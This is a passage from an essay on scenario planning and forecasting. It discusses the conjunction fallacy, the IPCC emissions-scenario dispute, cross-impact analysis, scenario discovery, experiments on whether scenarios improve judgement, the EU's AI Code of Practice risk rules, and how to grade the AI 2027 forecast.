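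The second half of this criticism goes beyond the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the story about scarce fuel describes a war that closes a shipping route. Readers may stop thinking about a refinery fire or a strike by tanker drivers, either of which would leave the country just as short of fuel. If they then contract with an oil supplier on a different route, they will be prepared for the war but not for the strike.

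Defenders of scenario planning reply that a scenario isn't a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says the same in its definition of "scenario". If nobody claims that the story will come true, its low probability is no objection to using it, just as the low probability of a fire is no objection to holding a fire drill.

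That answer is good when people use scenarios as their writers intended. But the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background paper for a workshop, says that many users of projections promptly drop or ignore the caveats and treat the figures as predictions. Some practitioners even see this as an advantage. Morgan quotes W. Larry Gregory, a supporter of the method, who wrote that scenarios can increase people's expectation that an event will occur, and that this "can be useful for gaining acceptance of a forecast".

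Morgan's evidence about past projections shows that long-range energy forecasts were poor and overconfident, but not that detailed storylines made them so. The workshop paper shows forecasts, made between 1960 and 1980, of US energy use in 2000. Even those with fairly wide margins of error missed the true figure. To show that detail misleads, the critics rely mainly on laboratory studies like the ones about Linda and Poland, in which people saw a sentence or two, not a set of contrasting futures. The workshop's organisers seem to have recognised this gap, because they asked participants whether Morgan and Keith's concerns were "overblown".

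### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

The IPCC's refusal to give probabilities caused a public dispute among climate researchers. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. According to Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, the scenarios came from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and the IPCC thought it impossible to say how likely any of them was. One reason, according to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, is that some of the uncertainty comes from things the researchers left out because they didn't know about them, and by definition nobody can put a number on that. The "unnamed routes" row in the food example has the same difficulty.

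The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the threatened damage was. Without them, analysts would have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". He had unsuccessfully urged the scenario writers to offer their own subjective estimates to help less expert users.

Two of those authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied to him in the same journal that July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which was most likely. Six years later, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still described assigning probabilities to scenarios as a subject of considerable debate. Supporters said that decision-makers would otherwise make up their own probabilities, without the techniques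 experts have for controlling bias. Opponents said that when researchers disagree about the models themselves, an expert's probability may misrepresent how much anyone knows.

To illustrate Schneider's worry, suppose 10 of the 40 scenarios led to more than a certain amount of warming. An official with no other information might well read this as a 25% chance. If one of the modelling teams had submitted another 20 scenarios above that level, the share would have been 30 out of 60, or 50%, although nobody had learned anything new about the climate. This would be another case of partition dependence, with scenarios in place of budget lines.

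The workshop paper gives one strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to these scenarios, which, as far as its authors know, the IPCC's scenario writers never used. A scenario that specifies emissions at every moment of a century is a single line through a space of possible futures, and the probability that reality will follow any line exactly is zero. But a region of that space can have a nonzero probability. For example, an expert can estimate the chance that emissions in 2050 will be between two given values. The same reasoning applies to the climate scenarios that replaced the 40.

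It also applies to the four futures for the food supply. Each box in the table is a broad category, and together the boxes cover every possibility, provided the planners say exactly how little fuel counts as "scarce". The probabilities of the boxes can therefore add up to 100%, although those of the stories inside them can't. This largely meets Schneider's demand, but Grubler and Nakicenovic could still ask where the experts would get their numbers for each box.

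Climate researchers kept using both approaches. Van Vuuren and Riahi describe one method that estimates a best guess and a range for every important quantity, and another that builds storylines around the major uncertainties and uses them to choose consistent values for everything else. People who prefer storylines can limit the harm from misleading detail in several ways.

### Checking whether the details fit together

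A well-written story can hide a contradiction. Cross-impact balance analysis looks for contradictions by breaking a scenario into separate factors and scoring how each one affects the others. Here is a small invented example, in which a positive score favours many export bans or high grain prices, and a negative score favours few bans or low prices:

| Condition | Effect on export bans | Effect on grain prices |
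|---|---|---|
| Poor harvests abroad | +2 | +2 |
| Good harvests abroad | −2 | −2 |
| Many export bans | | +3 |
| Few export bans | | −3 |
| High grain prices | +1 | |
| Low grain prices | −1 | |

Suppose a planner writes a story with good harvests, many export bans and high prices. The score for prices is −2 + 3 = +1, which fits the story. The score for bans is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours few bans, but the story has many, so it fails the test. Harvests depend on the weather here, so nothing in the table affects them. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: poor harvests with many bans and high prices, and good harvests with few bans and low prices.

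The result depends on the scores, which are judgements. If the planner changes that −2 to 0, having decided that good harvests do nothing to discourage bans, the story passes. It now describes a panic in which governments ban exports because prices are high, and prices stay high because of the bans. A careful analyst will therefore vary the scores to see which conclusions still hold.

In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes applying the method to the IPCC's emissions scenarios in her doctoral research, which Morgan supervised. The IPCC had presented the scenarios as equally plausible, but she found that some were much more consistent than others. Some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable situations that would tend to turn into something else. She also found that some futures with very high carbon emissions, possibly higher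 than any the IPCC had discussed, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became substantially more consistent when she gave global environmental policy more influence.

Checking combinations of factors by computer corrects two habits: accepting a combination of details because the story reads smoothly, and overlooking combinations that don't resemble the present. Ten factors with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check but which are too many for a group of experts to work through in discussion.

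Checking that a scenario is consistent doesn't show how likely it is. Schweizer notes that actual emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, but a few years of data are weak support for a scenario that covers a century. She treats assigning likelihoods as a later step. Until someone does that, the method could even make the conjunction fallacy worse. People thought Mr P. was more likely to be a murderer when a motive was added, and being told that all the details of a story fit together may be similarly persuasive.

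### Working back from a bad outcome

Another remedy is for planners to work backward from the result they fear, looking for as many ways as possible that it could come about. George Wright, a British researcher on decision-making, developed versions of this method for businesses, with Paul Goodwin in 2009 and James Derbyshire in 2014.

For climate change, Morgan suggests starting with the outcomes people care about most and asking what would have to happen to produce them. Analysts normally begin with emissions, then estimate the change in climate, the resulting damage and the cost. The early steps are so uncertain that, if analysts are honest about this uncertainty, the final range is often too wide to be useful.

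For the food supply, the feared outcome might be that half the population gets less than half a normal ration for a month. This could happen if the country has no grain, or has grain that it can't move or that people can't afford. A fuel shortage, a flood, a cyber-attack on the railways or an epidemic among lorry drivers could each stop grain from moving. A planner who had started with the war and the closed shipping route might never have thought of an epidemic. Planners can also list vulnerabilities, such as dependence on a single port, without specifying causes.

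Working backwards addresses Morgan's complaint that one story hides the others, but it doesn't ensure that the list of causes is complete. Even experts easily overlook what is missing, as the mechanics who studied a shortened fault tree did. The method also gives no probabilities. A planner who searches hard enough can find a possible cause for almost anything, and a long list of causes may make the outcome seem more likely than it is.

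Many people also find it difficult. Morgan and others tried to persuade the regional groups in a US national assessment of climate change, published in 2000, to work this way, but those without much analytical experience weren't comfortable with it.

In bounding analysis, a simpler related method, analysts consider what could make a quantity very high or very low. Schweizer used it to estimate American electricity demand in 2050. For the high case, she imagined serious climate damage that would lead people to switch from fossil fuels to electricity. Compared with a simple projection from past trends, widespread use of plug-in hybrids would add about 40% to demand, extra air conditioning about 10%, and heat pumps about 8%. For the low case, she assumed mild climate change and efficiency improvements that avoided 40% of expected demand.

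Her range was much wider than the one in official American energy projections, partly because the official reports only looked ahead to 2030. A wider range isn't necessarily better, since anyone can avoid being wrong by making the range wide enough. The list of reasons is more useful, because an electricity company can learn from it to watch how many people buy plug-in cars.

### Replacing one story with a range of conditions

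Scenario discovery uses a computer model to find out which details matter. Analysts run the model many times under different conditions and look for the range in which a plan fails.

Suppose the invented country plans to build its smaller grain stores, and an analyst runs a model of the food supply 1,000 times. Each run combines a different loss of imports, loss of fuel and domestic harvest. The plan fails in 200 runs, meaning that too many people go hungry. The analyst then searches for a simple description that fits most of the failures, and finds that imports fall by more than 60% and fuel by more than 40% in 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two figures show how good this description is:

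$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the region}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the region}}{\text{all runs in the region}} = \frac{150}{180} \approx 83\%$$

A description with low coverage misses many of the ways the plan can fail. One with low density includes many conditions in which the plan works. Improving one figure usually makes the other worse:

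| Description of the region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports fall by over 60% | 400 | 192 | 96% | 48% |
| Imports fall by over 60%, fuel by over 40% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, with a poor domestic harvest | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |
| One failed run, with every value specified | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 100% |

The last row resembles an ordinary detailed scenario. It describes a failure perfectly, which may be why such stories are convincing, but it covers only one failure in 200. Each added condition makes the description a more reliable sign of failure but also excludes more of the failures.

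The region also omits details that make no difference to the plan, such as who started a war or which shipping route closed, because the stores fail in the same way whatever the cause. Readers of an ordinary story have to guess which details matter, whereas the search identifies them.

The 83% is the share of runs in the region that fail, not the probability that the plan will fail if imports and fuel fall that far. The analyst chose the runs to cover a wide range of conditions, not in proportion to how likely those conditions are. Suppose each of the 30 successful runs in the region represents conditions ten times as likely as each of the 150 failures. The chance of failure within the region is then 150 out of 450, or 33%. Density also doesn't measure how likely the country is to enter the region. An official who hears "the plan fails 83% of the time" could easily make both mistakes.

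Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues described the idea behind this method in 2004, in response to the dispute over emissions scenarios. They contrasted two uses of the same sample of many thousands of runs. An analyst can weight the runs by probability and report a forecast, or sort them by whether a policy does well or badly and then look for inexpensive ways to protect against the bad ones.

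Planners can leave probabilities until the end, when there are fewer of them to argue about. Suppose a fuel reserve costs $100 million and would prevent half the failures in a region, each of which would do $10 billion of damage. The reserve prevents an expected $5 billion of damage per failure, so it is worth buying if the chance of a failure is above 2%. Two officials who put that chance at 5% and 30% can still agree to buy it. Lempert and colleagues give a similar example for climate policy, graphing how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be to justify abandoning a particular strategy.

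This only helps when the threshold falls outside the range of people's estimates. If the officials had put the chance at 0.1% and 5%, they would be back to arguing about probabilities. Lempert and colleagues also accept that forecasting first is probably more useful when scientists can define a problem well.

The method can't find anything that isn't in the model. If the model has no epidemics, no run will show the lorry drivers falling ill, and 1,000 runs may give a false impression of thoroughness. Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts still make subjective choices about which models, ranges and strategies to include. They say a critical reviewer should ask which plausible ones the analysts have neglected. The reviewer has to answer that without the computer's help, perhaps by working backwards from the bad outcome.

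### Attaching questions that events can answer

Planners cannot tell from any of these methods which future is coming. In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting questions. For each scenario, planners work out what they would expect to see in the next year or two if events were heading towards it, and turn these expectations into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers and revise them as news comes in.

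For the food supply, one question might be "Will any of the five largest wheat exporters ban exports before the end of next year?" Suppose the planners think there is a 30% chance that the country is heading for a future in which exporters stop selling. They expect an early ban with a probability of 60% in that future and 20% otherwise. Their forecast for the question is therefore

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

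If a ban happens, the chance that exporters will stop selling rises from 30% to 56% by Bayes' theorem, because that scenario contributes 0.18 of the ban's total probability of 0.32. If no ban happens, the chance falls to about 18%. Planners shouldn't rely on one answer, but they can gradually learn which scenario deserves attention from the answers to several questions on different subjects.

These methods mainly target overconfidence. The workshop paper summarises laboratory studies in which people gave ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should have fallen outside their widest ranges only 2% of the time, but it did so 5% to 50% of the time. Written forecasts let planners check whether they are overconfident too. They also guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's predictions as more accurate than they were. Vague scenarios make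 this bias worse, because whoever wrote one can nearly always point to something in it that came true.

Planners must assign probabilities to broad futures, such as exporters refusing to sell, not to the stories written about them. They also need to leave some probability for futures that none of the scenarios describes. Otherwise they will always see an export ban as confirming one of their existing stories, even if it is the start of something else.

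Some catastrophes give no early signs, so years of reassuring answers about laboratory accidents would be little help in judging whether one will happen tomorrow. Questions with clear answers can also miss what matters. For example, a government might delay every export licence without formally banning exports. A forecaster of rare disasters may also wait decades for enough results to show whether a 1% estimate was reasonable. Researchers have only begun to test whether any of these exercises improves people's judgement.

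### The EU's rule for AI developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025, asks companies to use both broad categories and detailed scenarios. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

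The code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI law, and that the Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

A company that signs the code must first list the risks from its model. Four are compulsory:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
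- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks under five very broad headings, such as risks to public health and risks to society as a whole. This is better than a residual category because it gives the company somewhere to start looking.

For each risk on the list, the company must then write "appropriate" scenarios in which the risk might materialise. This one-sentence rule lets the company choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, and it doesn't require them to differ from one another. A company could presumably write three similar stories about biological weapons and argue that this was appropriate, although the code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

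The company must next use the scenarios to model how each risk could become real, and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. This estimate is for the risk as a whole, not for any one scenario, so the code avoids treating a scenario as a forecast. But the company may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", which nobody can check against events.

Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates are closer to Scoblic and Tetlock's questions, because once a date passes, a model either has or hasn't exceeded that level.

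The scenarios also affect how hard the company tests its model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario. A company that imagines only amateurs could therefore set a lower standard than one that imagines a well-funded laboratory, although the code separately requires up-to-date testing methods. The code also calls for open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal some routes that no scenario included.

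One provision gives companies a reason not to look hard for new scenarios. A company can avoid some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions. To claim this, the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must also score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. These conditions limit the loophole, but the first is still easier to meet if the company imagines fewer scenarios.

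After a serious incident, the company must report the chain of events that led to it. Regulators could compare that chain with the scenarios the company wrote beforehand. Over several incidents, they would learn how often the actual chain was missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category needed this check on old lists.

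## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Planners who write several contrasting stories hope to become less sure of any one future. People tend to think a coherent story is more likely than it is, and they are also too confident in their own forecasts. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, suggested that scenario planning uses the first mistake to counteract the second. For example, a manager who feels sure of steady growth would take a collapse in demand more seriously after reading a detailed account of one.

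Using a persuasive story to correct an underestimate works well only if the story exaggerates the risk by about as much as the person underestimates it. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a collapse at 2% when it is really 10%. The story might raise his estimate to 10%, but it might equally raise it to 40%, which is further from the truth than 2%.

Schoemaker ran four experiments, two on how wide a range people gave for an uncertain quantity and two on whether their beliefs were consistent. In the experiments on ranges, MBA students chose a strategic issue and forecast figures such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. There was no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question a second time.

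Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seemed to find the opposite. Their 186 participants forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Some first read one scenario about how the quantity might change, others read two, and the rest read none. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than one.

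*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject. But Schoemaker's result is also about the width of the range people gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek's is about how sure people felt. An official can believe that wheat might cost anything from $150 to $350 a tonne next year and still feel sure that $250 is the best forecast. Kuhn and Sniezek measured ranges too, and found that these depended on the number and type of scenarios. Scenarios could therefore make people consider more futures and feel more satisfied with their forecasts.

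*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students reported the quality of their decisions themselves.

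### Three workshops with practitioners

Businesses had mostly success stories as evidence that scenario exercises work. Shell, which used scenarios, responded well to the 1973 oil crisis, and by 1981 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, reported using them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. The credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001 because its managers had considered futures without Enron and reduced their dependence on it. Such stories are easy to find afterwards, and companies have little reason to publicise exercises that didn't help. A review for the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large benefits often claimed, although the limited research available suggested that scenarios can make decisions more robust.

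To get evidence from people who make long-term decisions, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts to judge possible investments in roads, railways and ports over 30 years. A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Each expert then received one of three or four scenarios to read.

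In the morning, the experts met in groups, one for each scenario. They watched a video about their future, discussed what it would mean for the region, and used poker chips to mark investments as useful or wasteful in it. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, all the groups compared their results and answered a third time. The first two workshops gave these results:

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
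|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Judgements made both before and after | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Confidence before | 46% "highly certain" | 81.1% on average |
| Confidence after | 46% "highly certain" | 81.4% on average |

More than half the judgements changed, but overall confidence hardly changed because some experts became surer and others less sure. An expert can also change a judgement without changing confidence, by switching from a confident yes to a confident no. The advice shifted somewhat at the state department, where votes for an investment fell from 274 to 249.

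At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after the morning session, partly in line with their scenarios. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about it became more favourable. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable. But 156 of the 288 changes were about investments that the groups had found neither useful nor wasteful, and these judgements became more favourable about as often as they became less favourable. People who answer the same questions twice often give slightly different answers. The agencies wanted advice from everyone present, so there was no control group to show how often experts would have changed their judgements without scenarios.

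Experts who started at the highest level of confidence changed only about 36% of their judgements in either workshop, though they are the people who most need a remedy for overconfidence. Part of the difference comes from the scale, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty cannot become more favourable.

The third workshop is the most relevant to broad threat categories. Its 27 experts chose how a federal agency should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and choose projects later. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

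This looks like the effect that planners want, since flexible investments are useful in more futures, but some experts may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was, and the experts had just spent an afternoon discussing which investments suited every scenario. Phadnis and colleagues add that the experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and that a company like Shell uses scenarios continually rather than for one day.

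### When scenarios made decisions worse

Nobody can yet say whether the transport experts gave better advice after the workshops, because the investments have to serve for decades. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided this problem by inventing products for which they knew the best forecast. They showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. The students made a forecast for each product and divided 750 units of production capacity among the six.

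One group saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the mild best-case scenario mentioned good reviews and a favourable economy, and the mild worst-case scenario described a dispute with the supplier of an important part.

| Group | Average forecast error | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|
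| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 643 units |

Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units, and the best possible production plan would have sold 696. Scenarios made both the forecasts and the production decisions worse. They also did not reduce overconfidence, and almost every student in every group greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

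Goodwin and colleagues think the scenarios strengthened a habit people already have when reading graphs. If demand rose last week, people tend to expect it to stay high, even when the rise was random. For the steadier products, each unit by which the latest figure exceeded the average raised a student's forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them. Students who saw both scenarios seem to have believed the one that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. This is an inference from their forecasts, since nobody recorded what they paid attention to.

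The students did not notice the harm and rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. This is a good reason to be cautious about Meissner and Wulf's finding, and about any organisation that judges an exercise by asking participants whether it helped.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the computer generated demand without regard to the stories, so students did best to ignore them. In a real business, a dispute at a supplier would be worth knowing about. Goodwin and colleagues suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, or appointing someone to argue for the scenario that others are neglecting. They also cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident, but they did not test any of these remedies.

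One scenario can also affect how people judge another. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming either the best or the worst case. Their forecasts for one case depended on whether they had also seen the other. That is a mistake, because a second possible future doesn't change what would happen in the first. If a planner includes a dramatic story about war, readers may judge the story about drought next to it differently.

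The gap between scenarios can also influence people. In *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019) studied teams that pitch new projects with best-case and worst-case estimates of cash flow. A small gap between the two estimates made decision-makers more confident in the team's expertise and more likely to choose an ambitious project over a conventional one. A team that honestly reports a wide range of outcomes may therefore lose to one that has considered fewer possibilities.

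### Experts who imagined too much

Before his work on attaching questions to scenarios, Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' political predictions and checking them against events. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt all of them, and found that foxes made better forecasts. Scenario exercises ought to help hedgehogs by making them think more like foxes.

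Tetlock tried a scenario exercise with experts around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 100%. They then gave a probability to each of many more detailed possibilities, which combined election results, the referendum, the state of the economy and the amount of ill feeling. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

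This is subadditivity again, and the average is close to the 164% from the Tel Aviv physicians. But each physician judged only one outcome, whereas individual experts in Tetlock's study gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2006), says that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. They may have known enough to find every story plausible, and been less ready than hedgehogs to dismiss the ones that didn't fit a theory. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse.

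Scaling the probabilities down to total 100% can leave them distorted. Suppose an expert initially gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, the scenarios in which it stays together total 88%, and those in which it breaks up total 70%. Dividing both by 158% gives 56% and 44%. The figures now total 100%, but the estimate for a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence.

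Something like this happened to the foxes. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones from the exercise. Collins reports that this shift reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals, because a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens in Canada. Econlib notes that the exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who gave a break-up a higher probability beforehand was not obviously unreasonable.

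Defenders of scenario planning can also object that Tetlock had people assign probabilities to scenarios, which the usual method avoids. But a minister who has read four scenarios and has to divide a budget still forms some view of how likely each one is, and if he never writes those views down, he won't see that they are inconsistent.

The exercises did reduce hindsight bias. LeCompte says that when experts worked through scenarios based on actual past conditions, they remembered their own earlier forecasts more accurately, though still imperfectly. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

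Training may prevent some of the confusion. In a later forecasting tournament, which Tetlock helped to run, forecasters had less than an hour of training a year in either probability or scenarios. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training taught people to question assumptions, identify what drives events, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. The Canadian exercise encouraged people to imagine more without teaching them this last check. Collins calls the tournament training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions.

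Planners could also skip the scenarios and ask about every outcome. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers to a question into intervals and asked people how likely each interval was to contain the correct answer. In three experiments, this made people less likely to give ranges that were too narrow, and the improvement carried over to later questions in the usual format.

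However, Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and found that giving a likelihood for every outcome usually made them more overconfident. Hu and Simmons had expected the reverse, and think the exercise reinforced what people already believed. They also say that design flaws in earlier studies make the favourable results hard to interpret. Schoemaker's findings conflict with those of Kuhn and Sniezek in a similar way. Haran and colleagues measured the width of people's ranges, while Hu and Simmons measured people's confidence in a single prediction. An exercise that improves one may not improve the other, so planners have reason to check both.

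### How to grade a detailed scenario

Readers can also check a published scenario against later events. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about artificial intelligence over the following few years. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, and in one, AI kills nearly everyone.

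One objection to AI 2027, based on the Linda problem, is that adding details makes the whole story less likely. The scenario's authors have explained that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year for the main breakthrough, not the middle of their range. That is a reasonable defence of the date, but the most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, the breakthrough will probably come in some other year.

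Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months. The 65% figure measures only pace, and the individual predictions and the scenario as a whole need separate scores.

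A score for pace measures whether events happen earlier or later than forecast. A forecaster can describe the right events in the right order and still get the timing wrong by years, which matters a great deal to a government that has to prepare. A forecaster can also get the pace right for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

Separate predictions need a standard of comparison. Getting 16 of 20 right is less impressive if someone who assumed that recent trends would continue would have got 15. Collins says that Tetlock's experts did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends, so this is a demanding standard. Predictions also need probabilities. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the author was nearly certain of the four that failed or thought they were close calls.

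The complete scenario will almost certainly be wrong in some detail, so it is more useful to ask whether the early events, if they happen, make the important later ones more likely. This is true only if the early events would have been less likely in a world where the later ones never happen. For example, the two endings of *AI 2027* share every event before the story splits, so even if all of those events happened as predicted, they could not show which ending to expect.

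### Testing preparation for rare disasters

These experiments measured ranges, confidence, forecasts and preferences between investments. They didn't test whether people who take part in scenario exercises are better prepared when a rare catastrophe happens. Testing that by waiting for real catastrophes would take a very long time.

Suppose researchers choose 100 towns at random for scenario exercises and compare them with 100 similar towns. If each town has a 1% chance of a serious disaster every year, about ten towns in each group will have one over a decade. The disasters will differ so much in size and type that the researchers could easily miss even a large benefit from the exercises. A pandemic would reach all 200 towns and make the comparison easier, but it might not come for thirty years, and by then most of the people who took part would have retired.

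Surprise drills would be a quicker test. Researchers could randomly assign emergency offices to three groups. The first would practise one detailed flood scenario, the second would practise several disasters more briefly, and the third would spend the same time on ordinary training. Six months later, every office would face two unannounced drills, one on a flood and one on a disaster that none had practised, such as a long power cut. The researchers would measure how long each office took to get clean water to everyone in its area.

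The first group would probably do best in the flood. The power cut would show how much of that advantage carries over to other emergencies, which planners need to know when comparing a specific measure with a general one. The power cut is also an imagined scenario, so people outside the emergency services should write it, and the offices shouldn't see it beforehand.
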